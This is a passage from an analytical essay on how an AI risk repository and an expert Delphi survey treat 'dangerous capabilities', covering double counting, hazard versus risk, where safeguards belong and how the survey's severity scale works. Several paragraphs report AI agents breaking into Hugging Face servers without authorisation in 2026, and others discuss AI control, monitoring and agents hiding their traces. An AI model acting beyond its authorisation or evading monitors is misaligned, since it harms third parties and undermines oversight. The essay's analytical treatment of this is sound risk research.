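2. Nobody knows in advance which of these will trigger the harm, and preventing one of them leaves the others.
3. The developer can act on the ability at one point, before any of them occurs.

If all three are true, people who manage AI risks should track the ability itself as well as what might trigger it. Saeri and colleagues make part of this argument when they discuss why experts hold developers responsible. A single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development, so measures applied to the model could reduce several risks at once.

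The premise of a shared precondition clearly holds for cyber-offence. Criminals want that skill, and the Hugging Face incident showed that models can use it unasked. The premise is less convincing for some other capabilities in 7.2. Situational awareness is dangerous mainly in a misaligned system, and a criminal would gain little from a model's ability to recognise a test. The ability to guide a novice through laboratory work matters mainly for misuse. A category that covers every trigger is therefore more useful for some of the eight capabilities than for others.

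A simple calculation supports the premise about triggers. Suppose a model can shut down hospital networks, and that over five years there is a 6% chance that criminals use it to cause a disaster, a 3% chance that it causes one by acting against its developer's wishes, and a 1% chance that an error in testing causes one. If these are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99), or 9.7%. A regulator who looked only at risks above 8% would ignore all three causes if they were assessed separately, but would notice the capability's combined risk. If the police stopped every criminal, the chance of a disaster would still be about 4%.

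The premise about a single point of intervention is the weakest. If the developer removed the ability, the chance of all three kinds of disaster would fall to nearly zero. But developers usually want to keep the ability for defenders and researchers, and their other measures often work against only some of the triggers. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened access to its models' weights, which should hinder thieves as well as misaligned models. It also put more effort into alignment and into monitoring its models' reasoning, which would do little to stop a criminal with a stolen copy. AISI responded to its own incident with tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, none of which changed what a model could do.

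A developer can also act only on its own models. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable cyber capabilities soon. If that happens, a hospital would still face danger from those models even if OpenAI had removed the capabilities from all of its own.

Despite these weaknesses, the argument gives developers and regulators good reason to track dangerous capabilities separately when they decide what to test, which models to secure and who may use them. But this does not mean that dangerous capabilities should be ranked alongside misuse and misalignment.

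### Counting the same harm twice

If the regulator in the hospital example lists dangerous capabilities at 9.7%, criminals at 6%, misaligned systems at 3% and errors at 1%, anyone who adds these up will get 19.7%. That is about twice the true figure, because every possible disaster appears once under its cause and again under the capability.

The Delphi panel's estimates of catastrophic harm, 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, can't be added together for the same reason. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe across the categories, and they say the outcomes are probably correlated.

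Double counting can distort a ranking of risks even if nobody adds the categories together. A category that includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents will tend to rank above one that includes only harm from misalignment, because it is broader. Its high rank may reflect its breadth as much as the danger of the capabilities in it.

A defender of the category could reply that the repository contains other preconditions. Competition between developers, weak governance and lack of transparency also do much of their harm by making other risks worse, so it would be strange to include them and leave out capabilities. This is a good reply for a catalogue, because its users want to find every danger and can tolerate some duplicates. It is less persuasive for a ranking, where it only shows that several rows have the same problem.

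The repository's two taxonomies can already be used together to reduce the overlap. Slattery and colleagues suggest picking a subject from one and filtering it by cause with the other. For network attacks, a researcher could separate those that people intend, those that AI systems carry out in pursuit of a goal, and those that nobody intends. Each attack would then count once, and it would still be clear that they all depend on the same skill. The Delphi study used only the domain taxonomy. Saeri and colleagues say finer categories would have overburdened panellists, who already had to rate severity in two scenarios as well as vulnerability and responsibility.

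### Putting a probability on a hazard

The other main objection is that the category confuses a hazard with a risk. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 7.2 as covering "the inherent danger from AI capabilities themselves", which is a hazard. But the survey's panellists had to estimate how probable various levels of harm were, which is a question about risk. That meant guessing who would get hold of capable models, how the models would behave and how well the safeguards would work.

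According to its July disclosure, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face incident, a research prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps did not remove what the model had learned, so anyone who managed to decrypt and run it could presumably still use its hacking skills. The hazard is therefore much the same as before, but the probability of harm from that copy, and so the risk, must be far lower.

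Panellists could reasonably disagree about how much of the resulting harm to attribute to a capability. One panellist faced a similar question about lack of transparency and gave it a low but nonzero chance of harm, reasoning that it was hardly a risk in itself because other categories captured its bad effects better. Even if two experts expected the same events, one who reasoned this way about dangerous capabilities would give a low figure, while one who included every resulting attack and accident would give a high one.

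Readers of the survey can also mistake a forecast of harm for a forecast of capability. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens by putting the chance of AI "gaining dangerous weapons capabilities" or causing mass harm at one in five. This combines 7.2 and 4.2, although the article later lists them separately. It also suggests that the panel estimated how likely AI is to gain the capabilities, when the panel estimated how likely catastrophic harm is to result from them. That probability could be one in five even if some model were certain to have the capabilities.

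## Whether danger belongs to the model or to its use

If a model can be certain to have dangerous capabilities while the chance of catastrophe is only one in five, something besides those capabilities must determine whether the harm happens. For misuse, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is mostly the setting in which people use the model. In their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, they challenge the assumption that developers can make AI safe by working on the model alone.

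In this debate, "model" means the trained network alone, and "system" means a set-up built around it, with instructions, tools and filters. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction, which the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls "somewhat artificial".

### Why an ordinary email can be part of a crime

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person, using only public information. But a phishing email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The attachment or linked web page makes the email malicious, and the criminal doesn't have to show either to the model.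 A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write emails, which would also block harmless uses such as marketing emails.

Their general argument runs as follows:

1. Whether an output causes harm depends on the context in which someone uses it.
2. The model has no access to that context, and an adversary can keep it hidden.
3. Therefore, nobody can settle questions of misuse at the level of the model, and defences against misuse belong mainly elsewhere.

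According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the best defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. These act where attackers use a model's output, and they work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They apply the argument to biology too. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are about synthetic biology in general, so guaranteeing that a model never helps one would require it to refuse all bioengineering questions. For disinformation, they cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a strictly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

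Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse. They think its argument applies less strongly to many other failures, such as accidents and reward hacking, which they do not analyse in full. They make exceptions for a few outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also say that testing and aligning models is useful, though not enough. Even if the argument is sound, it covers only one of the three routes to harm in the AI Risk Repository's definition of dangerous capabilities.

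### The cost of refusing

A correction to the essay reveals a gap in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented, so the case fits their rule. They agreed, but added that many developers make their models refuse all requests for nude images, and that this is a worthwhile trade-off. Refusing all requests for emails would be much harder to justify.

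So a model can lack the context and still be a good place for a defence, provided that refusing everyone costs little compared with the harm it prevents. Let p be the share of requests that come from people who mean harm, H the expected harm from answering one of them, and B the benefit of answering an honest request. Refusing all such requests does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for a business email comes from a criminal, a phishing email does $1,000 of harm on average, and a legitimate email is worth $1 to the user. Refusing would prevent about 10 cents of harm per request and lose about $1 of benefit, so the model should answer. Now suppose 1 in 10,000 requests for detailed instructions on making a virus spread more easily comes from someone who would use them in an attack. If the small chance of a pandemic makes the expected harm from answering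 an attacker $100 million, and answering a legitimate researcher is worth $1,000, refusing would prevent $10,000 of harm per request and lose about $1,000 of benefit. The model should refuse, although it has no more information about the user than in the email case.

The argument is therefore weakest for the most specific help with mass harm. It is stronger for general questions about growing cells or repairing laboratory equipment, where each answer adds little danger and refusing would frustrate thousands of students. Developers seem to reason similarly. The written rules they use to shape their models' behaviour include a flat ban on giving serious help to anyone who seeks mass-casualty weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

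### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with the essay *AI Safety Is Sometimes a Model Property*, published in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law. O'Keefe agrees with a number of their points but objects to the blanket claim in their title. By "sometimes a model property," O'Keefe means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, while other measures belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. Choosing the best place to intervene takes skill and careful thought, and O'Keefe thinks it is unhelpful to rule out either the model or its context in advance.

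The two essays contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly ask where someone can judge whether a use is safe, while O'Keefe asks where someone can make it safer. An inspector at a quarry can't tell from the crates of explosives whether anyone will get hurt, but the owner can still reduce the danger by buying an explosive that is harder to set off.

Some measures change the model in this way without any judgment about its users. *Position* (2026), which treats controlling capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, describes three kinds of measure. Developers can control what goes into the training data, alter the trained model, or add guardrails that check its inputs, outputs and actions. Only the guardrails sit outside the model. The paper recommends combining all three because they fail in different ways.

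Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works against refusals, which depend on telling good requests from bad ones, but not against removing an ability, because a model without knowledge of virology can't help a bioterrorist in any context. That gap in knowledge also remains when someone downloads the model, while the developer's filters and account checks do not.

Removal deprives honest virologists of the model's help too. *Position* also lists compositional generalisation as an open problem, since a model may be able to reassemble a removed ability from harmless pieces of knowledge. These are good reasons to use removal sparingly, but they don't show that it is futile.

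### Measuring what a model adds

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. If criminals already defraud 200 companies a year and would defraud 205 after the release of a new model, the model's marginal risk is five companies a year. Both men helped to develop a method for assessing this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which deals with models whose weights anyone can download. It has six steps:

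1. Identify the threat, including who might attack and how.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) explains that the method covers every stage leading to harm, including defences far from the model. The institute cites an MIT study as a warning about what can go wrong when researchers assess open models without comparing them with closed models or a web search.

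The collaboration judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software weaknesses. It knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models for this, and attackers could already use closed models and other machine-learning tools. A company can monitor use of its closed model, but that might not help much, because looking for weaknesses is often legitimate and the company would have to work out which users were attackers. The collaboration judged the marginal risk to be substantial for sexual images made without consent, since people had already used open models to alter vast numbers of images.

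Marginal risk is similar to uplift, but it measures how releasing a model affects society as a whole, including its defences, rather than how much the model helps one actor. The results go out of date quickly. The finding on software weaknesses relied on a lack of evidence in early 2024, when models were much worse at hacking, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The comparison with existing models also has the moving-baseline problem that OpenAI avoids by comparing its models with the tools of 2021.

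Models still need testing under this framework. Narayanan and Kapoor say that any model can be misused, so red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, should instead give early warning of new things attackers could do. For instance, testers should find out when AI can automate a whole attack, from scanning a victim's social media profiles and writing the phishing email to stealing data and covering the traces.

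That is very close to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The main difference is that the results would go to the people who build defences as well as to the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer with no way to prevent such an attack would be better off not finding out that its model could power one. If it did find out, it would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model that people could use for attacks.

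### Agents and missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about models that answer requests. By 2026, models also worked as agents for hours or days, which changes the argument. A chatbot that writes a phishing email has no access to the attachment, but an agent that runs the whole scam also builds the false login page and collects the passwords, so its own record of the work contains the evidence of a crime.

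The first premise still holds for agents. An agent that breaks into a company's server may be committing a crime, or it may be running a test that the company hired a security firm to do. The commands could be identical, and the only difference is whether the server's owner gave permission.

The second premise, that the model lacks the context, is less secure. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. No malicious user was hiding anything from the agents, and some of them already had enough context to doubt that the attack was authorised. When a system acts without a malicious user, it is missing less of the relevant context.

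Agents can still lack important context. A criminal can falsely claim to own a server, or divide a job among several agents so that each part looks innocent. An agent can also mistake a real company for part of an exercise. Even when all the evidence is available, the harm may not be visible in any single step. OpenAI said in a July 2026 post about long-running models, which jemal young quotes in an online forum, that checking individual actions is no longer enough to follow the intent behind the whole sequence. A monitor that reads the full record has a better chance of doing so, and it is part of the system rather than the model.

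The people who run a system can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking users' identities or their links to an institution. The model could then answer a sensitive question from a verified virologist and refuse the same question from an anonymous account. This weakens the premise about context but supports the view that defences belong outside the model, because the identity check is outside it. Verification can't stop a real scientist with bad intentions, though, and nobody checks the identity of a person who runs a downloaded model at home.

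The conclusion that defences belong mainly outside the model is hardest to defend when the agent itself causes the trouble. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to obey the law, since agents will be increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. An agent that reliably refused to break into strangers' computers would not have attacked Hugging Face, however badly OpenAI had secured the test. Such reliability is a property of the model's behaviour, and it would be useful wherever the agent worked.

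Better security around the agent would also have prevented the attack. The essay *Engineering a Safer World* applies systems thinking even to the risk of AI escaping human control, treating safety as a property of the whole system. On this view, it would be a mistake to blame only the model or only the test environment.

But defences outside the model protect people only if somebody uses them. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. A model used inside a company may have more access and weaker safeguards than the public version, so a good disposition in the model may matter most there.

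### The critics in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their position further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society and still be "normal", rather than as something like a separate species. The agent incidents of 2026 seriously tested that view because the agents had acted in ways nobody asked for.

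In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks during pre-release development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They now consider cyber-offence an urgent risk because its unusual properties let agents carry it out autonomously.

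They still think alignment alone can't prevent such incidents. In their view, companies would do more good by spending extra money on AI control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do, than on alignment. They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but controlling more capable agents will require further research. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

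Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for control is reasonable for the agents they had seen, which were bad at hiding their traces, but more doubtful for future agents that might be good at it. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities, provided companies and governments invest enough. If it can't, the agent's own behaviour will matter more, and so will the question of whether to build such a capable agent at all.

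Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They favour "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which alignment is only one part, and want resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections that would work even if some models are unaligned and available to anyone.

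This position is milder than the 2024 title, since a portfolio that includes alignment includes work on models. The three also plan frequent tests of the limits of what AI agents can do on long, messy tasks, including AI research. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning of the effects. They would have no reason to run such tests if they thought the model's abilities were unimportant.

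### One model and two patching times

Both sides can accept that a dangerous capability is a hazard of the model, and that the size of the risk depends on how people use the model and what defences exist.

Suppose attackers use a certain model to turn newly published software flaws into working attacks. They have the same chance of succeeding each day and need m days on average. If an organisation takes t days to repair the flaw, the probability that the attack is ready first is

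P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

| | Attackers need 10 days on average | Attackers need 1 day on average |
|---|---|---|
| Bank repairs the flaw in 2 days | 18% | 86% |
| Hospital repairs the flaw in 20 days | 86% | Almost 100% |

With the weaker model, the bank is much safer than the hospital, even though both face the same attackers with the same tool. This difference illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's point, and nobody could have predicted it by testing the model. With the stronger model, the bank is as exposed as the hospital was before, although it has done nothing wrong. To get back to 18%, it would have to repair flaws in about five hours. A developer who delays the stronger model, or limits who can use it, gives both organisations time to prepare.

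The calculation also helps explain why wide access to a useful tool can be a problem. In a follow-up essay later in May 2024, O'Keefe argued that spreading a technology that favours defence can still increase risk. This could happen if attackers adopted it before slower defenders such as the hospital did.

Several researchers now study the defending side. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable a society is to advanced AI and how well it could cope. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between sectors. It also argues that resilience depends less on how companies develop models than on how and where people deploy them.

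The best place for a defence depends on the harm. Email scanners can deal with most phishing, but safeguards on the model deserve more weight against a new pathogen, because vaccines take a long time to develop and refusing the most specific requests has little downside. Cyber-offence calls for both kinds of defence, since defenders can repair software, but a sufficiently capable model may find flaws faster than they can fix them.

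## How experts are asked how bad and how likely the harm is

Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often dangerous capabilities lead to one. When such records are missing, risk analysts often ask experts for estimates. One way to do this is the Delphi method. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment with it in 1963. Experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Because the answers are anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous professor, who can then change their mind without embarrassment.

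Saeri and colleagues used this method to compare 24 AI risks, including dangerous capabilities. The meaning of the resulting probabilities depends on who answered, how the survey defined harm and how panellists understood the question.

### Who answered

The research team recruited panellists in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public form where people could nominate themselves, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for the first two methods, through which 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) took part.

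To qualify, a person needed at least two years in a relevant job (for example at an AI research lab, a government AI agency or a think tank) or three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. Of the 272 people who qualified, 269 met the first criterion and 228 met both. Requiring more experience might have left a very small panel, because few people had worked on the risks of general-purpose AI for much longer than two years.

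Of the panellists whose employer the paper records, 45% worked at universities and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, whose staff see new models and test results before anyone else. North Americans and Europeans made up 79% of those with a recorded region. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, also lists staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms among the panellists. Many panellists are co-authors of the paper. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, but Saeri and colleagues say it did not influence the data or the analysis.

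Panellists decided for themselves which of the 24 subjects they were expert enough to rate. Of the panel, 120 (44%) chose dangerous capabilities and 84 (31%) chose weapons and cyberattacks. The most popular subject was lack of transparency, with 163, and the least popular was environmental harm, with 34. The average panellist claimed expertise in more than eight subjects, for a total of 2,296 claims.

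Respondents claimed expertise in many subjects, but the screening questions checked only for general experience with AI risk. Nobody checked the claims about particular subjects, so the "120 experts on dangerous capabilities" are people who described themselves that way. One of them might have written policy about dangerous capabilities without ever testing a model or working in a virology laboratory. The size of the risk also depends on criminals, regulators and hospital IT departments, and hardly anyone is an expert on all of these as well as on models, which limits the damage done by the lack of checking.

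### What panellists saw between rounds

In the first round, in September 2025, panellists gave ratings and could add written reasons. In October, they saw histograms of the group's ratings and other people's anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. In November, they did the same with the October results. Of the panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

The survey software filled in each panellist's earlier answers. This saved a lot of work in a survey that covered 24 risks, two scenarios, seven kinds of organisation or person and 14 sectors of the economy. It also made keeping an old answer the easiest choice, so an unchanged estimate doesn't show that the panellist reconsidered it.

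The comments came with a summary written by an AI system. In a misalignment example from the supplement, the summary contrasts panellists who expected AI agents to mount long, sophisticated cyberattacks by 2030 with others who thought that AI systems have no real goals. Twelve full comments followed. One panellist quoted the summary's line about goals and replied that an agent can pursue a goal in the sense that matters without having goals as humans do. The method is supposed to produce exchanges like this. However, a busy panellist might have read only the summary, and anything it left out would then have had little influence.

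The supplement's example of feedback on severity is labelled as from the third round, while its example for vulnerability (how exposed different groups are to a risk) is labelled as from the second and third. If the labels are exact, panellists could revise their severity estimates only once after seeing everyone else's. The paper's results section reports a single set of severity distributions and doesn't show how much panellists changed their estimates between rounds.

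Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, but one variant, the policy Delphi, is designed to bring out disagreement. Saeri and colleagues set a rule for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. For instance, at least 90% of the ratings had to fall within one point of the median. They set no such rule for severity, because each panellist gave a whole distribution rather than a single rating. The published severity figures are averages, which don't show whether the panellists agreed.

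### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

To compare risks as different as cyberattacks and job losses, the panel needed a common scale. The team adapted one from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and from severity scales by Simon Mylius. It has five levels, each with examples in ten areas of harm. Three of the areas look like this:

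| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
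| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy.

Some levels cover a much wider range of harm than others. "Severe" physical harm runs from about a hundred casualties to a million deaths, so a poisoning that killed 150 people and an epidemic that killed 900,000 would get the same rating. In the financial column, the top of the range for the same level is only 100 times the bottom.

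The financial column also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In the original version, catastrophic losses started at $10 billion. Six experts tested the survey by talking through their reasoning as they filled it in, and they objected that this threshold was too low because estimates of the damage from some risks, such as cybercrime, already exceeded $10 billion a year. The team raised the bottom of the catastrophic level to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion.

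Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap and give the example of a $50 billion loss, which belongs to no level. They decided against a sixth level because it would have made the survey more tiring without adding much precision. But they could have closed the gap by extending "severe" up to $100 billion.

The gap matters for dangerous capabilities because a large cyberattack could plausibly cost tens of billions of dollars. A panellist who saw a 15% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 10% chance of losses in the gap would report a 15% chance of catastrophe if they rounded losses in the gap down, and a 25% chance if they rounded them up.

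### Dividing 100 points

For each risk, the survey asked panellists to assume business as usual, meaning that organisations and governments carry on as they are without adding AI-specific mitigations. It then asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from 2025 to 2030, as worded in the question MIT FutureTech published with the results. Panellists answered by dividing 100 points among the five levels. They did the same for a second scenario, in which people make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

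The team chose five years because they thought a shorter period would tie answers too closely to the abilities of current models, while 10 to 15 years would add uncertainty without making the answers more useful.

Dividing points lets panellists express uncertainty. A panellist who thinks a risk will probably cause minor harm but might cause a disaster can put most of the points on level 2 and a few on level 5. If they had to choose one level, they would have to leave out the disaster or overstate its likelihood.

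The researchers then turned each set of points into a score called expected severity. If p₁ is the probability of negligible harm, p₂ the probability of minor harm, and so on, then

expected severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, includes a worked example in which a panellist gives 20 points to negligible harm, 30 to minor, 30 to substantial, 15 to severe and 5 to catastrophic.

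| Level | Probability | Level × probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2. Minor | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3. Substantial | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 4. Severe | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 5. Catastrophic | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Expected severity | | 2.55 |

The chart also shows the chance of substantial harm or worse, which in this example is 30 + 15 + 5, or 50%.

Expected severity is a convenient summary, but it treats the five levels as equally spaced. Moving from severe to catastrophic adds one point, the same as moving from negligible to minor, although the first step could mean a million deaths and the second a few broken bones. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3.0, and so does a risk with an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm.

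Converting the same example to money shows how much information the expected severity score leaves out. Suppose each level costs the smallest sum in its range. The 5% chance of catastrophe then contributes $5 billion to the expected loss, and the other four levels together contribute about $15 million. If a safeguard moved those 5 percentage points from catastrophic to severe, the expected severity would barely change, from 2.55 to 2.50, but the expected loss would fall from about $5 billion to about $20 million. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than the score to anyone who cares mostly about disasters.

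### Three ways to read the question

The wording left panellists some important choices, but they were told how to rate a risk that could cause harm in several of the ten areas. They were to use the highest level reached in any area. Harm is therefore catastrophic if it passes the threshold in one area, even if it is mild in the other nine.

Catastrophe is much more likely than a million deaths, because passing any one threshold counts. For example, a panellist might see a 3% chance that dangerous capabilities kill more than a million people, a 12% chance that they cost more than $100 billion, and a 10% chance that they pass the threshold in one of the other areas. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.97 × 0.88 × 0.90), or about 23%. They would probably overlap, which would lower the total somewhat, but the panellist could still give an answer above 20%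 while thinking that deaths on that scale were very unlikely.

The second choice is whether to judge the worst single event or the total over five years. If criminals used AI in 30 attacks that cost $4 billion each, every attack would be severe, but the total of $120 billion would be catastrophic. The wording fits either reading. The team seems to have had totals in mind, because its reason for raising the threshold relied on yearly damage from cybercrime. At least some panellists also used totals. The one who cited AI-enhanced drones added up casualties over the war in Ukraine, and another who wrote about discrimination added up annual losses from biased decisions.

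The survey also didn't specify what to compare the harm with. One panellist asked whether it meant harm in absolute terms or compared with a world without AI, and gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. Whether any resulting deaths count as harm from the formula depends on what the doctors would have done without it. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post about the study, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if the question covered every source of risk instead of only AI. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed.

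For dangerous capabilities, this raises the problem of uplift again, which is how much harm AI adds. Suppose hackers would cause $80 billion of damage by 2030 without AI and $110 billion with it. A panellist who counts all damage from attacks that involve AI might call it catastrophic. A panellist who counts only what AI added would get $30 billion, which falls into the gap in the scale. The second reading is better for setting priorities because it measures what safeguards on AI could prevent, but the wording doesn't require it.

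### What the panel estimated

Under business as usual, these were the five risks with the highest expected severity:

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | 95% interval | Panellists claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4 | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6 | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5 | 84 |
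| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8 | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1 | 71 |

Dangerous capabilities come first in the paper's list, but the margin is too small to appear in the rounded scores. Their half-point lead over weapons and cyberattacks in the chance of catastrophe is also tiny compared with the width of either interval. The results support the claim that dangerous capabilities are among the risks that worried the panel most, but not that the panel considered them worse than weapons and cyberattacks, even ignoring the overlap between the two categories.

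The probabilities of catastrophe separate the five risks more clearly than the scores do. False information scores almost as high as dangerous capabilities, but its probability of catastrophe is little more than half as large. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, the panel expected somewhat more harm from false information, with an average score of about 3.2 compared with about 3.1 for dangerous capabilities. Both averages are a little above "substantial".

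The survey's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a convenient reference level, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. They also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not frequencies checked against events.

The team calculated the 95% interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the actual answers and seeing how much the average varies. An interval of 16.9% to 26.4% indicates how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true chance of catastrophe probably lies in that range, or that most panellists answered within it.

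Many panellists must have given answers well outside this interval. An interval this wide around the average of 120 answers would require the answers to have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody can answer below 0%, this implies a lopsided distribution, with many low answers and some very high ones. For example, if 70% of panellists said 5% and the other 30% said 60%, the spread would be about right and the average would be 21.5%, though no panellist would have given an answer close to that. The paper reports that panellists disagreed most about the extremes, and that dangerous capabilities was among the subjects with more disagreement.

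The 21.5% is the average number of points out of 100 that panellists gave to the catastrophic level. On the study's website, MIT's *Delphi findings* describes the bars in one chart as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". This could be misread to mean that about a fifth of panellists picked that level, but panellists did not pick a level.

In a separate question, all respondents, whatever their expertise, could choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Dangerous capabilities appeared in 21.6% of these lists, level with the loss of a shared sense of reality. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation with 22.1%. The 21.6% is a share of respondents, and its closeness to the 21.5% probability is a coincidence.

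When experts chose three of the 24 risks, 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. That is well above the 12.5% expected if they had chosen at random, but nearly four in five left them out. The paper says that all 272 experts answered this question, but the number who answered was probably smaller, because no whole number out of 272 rounds to 21.6%, while 46 out of 213 does.

The full panel placed weapons and cyberattacks above dangerous capabilities, although the specialists had rated the two about equally. A weapon or a cyberattack is easier to picture than an ability, which might explain the difference. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more salient to experts judging outside their own field. The specialists may also have been unusually worried about their own subjects. The two questions were different too, since one was about concern and the other about defined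 levels of harm.

### The reasons panellists gave

Only two of the five printed comments on dangerous capabilities explain a severity rating. In one of them, the comment about drones, the expert also argued that even pragmatic mitigations could not keep the harm below 100 deaths. Severe harm starts at about 100 casualties, so this amounts to ruling out the three lower levels.

The other describes how the danger could grow. Models gain abilities, work as agents with tools, and spread through open release faster than testers and regulators can keep up. They may help novices with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and may automate persuasion. Poor coordination between the labs that build models and the organisations that run them would leave society exposed.

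In two more comments, panellists explained why they put dangerous capabilities among their top concerns. One pointed out that people already use AI to find software weaknesses and write phishing messages, and feared that it could help non-experts make known chemical and biological weapons and help experts invent new ones. The other chose risks that would be hard to reverse, and argued that nobody will be able to contain these abilities once they have spread. This panellist called the risks "low-probability but high-impact", which fits poorly with an average of 21.5% and gives some idea of how much the panel differed. The fifth comment is that developers of specialised biology models are uniquely able to reduce the danger from them.

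In the main text, another panellist argues that the risk can be expected to persist even with safeguards, because dangerous abilities emerge as developers scale up their systems and are therefore hard to predict.

These are sensible reasons for concern, and later events have supported some of them. For instance, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used tools and abilities that their developer had failed to contain. But in most of the comments, the experts don't explain how they arrived at a number. Someone who reads that open models are spreading faster than regulation has reason to raise an estimate, but can't tell whether to raise it to 8% or 40%.

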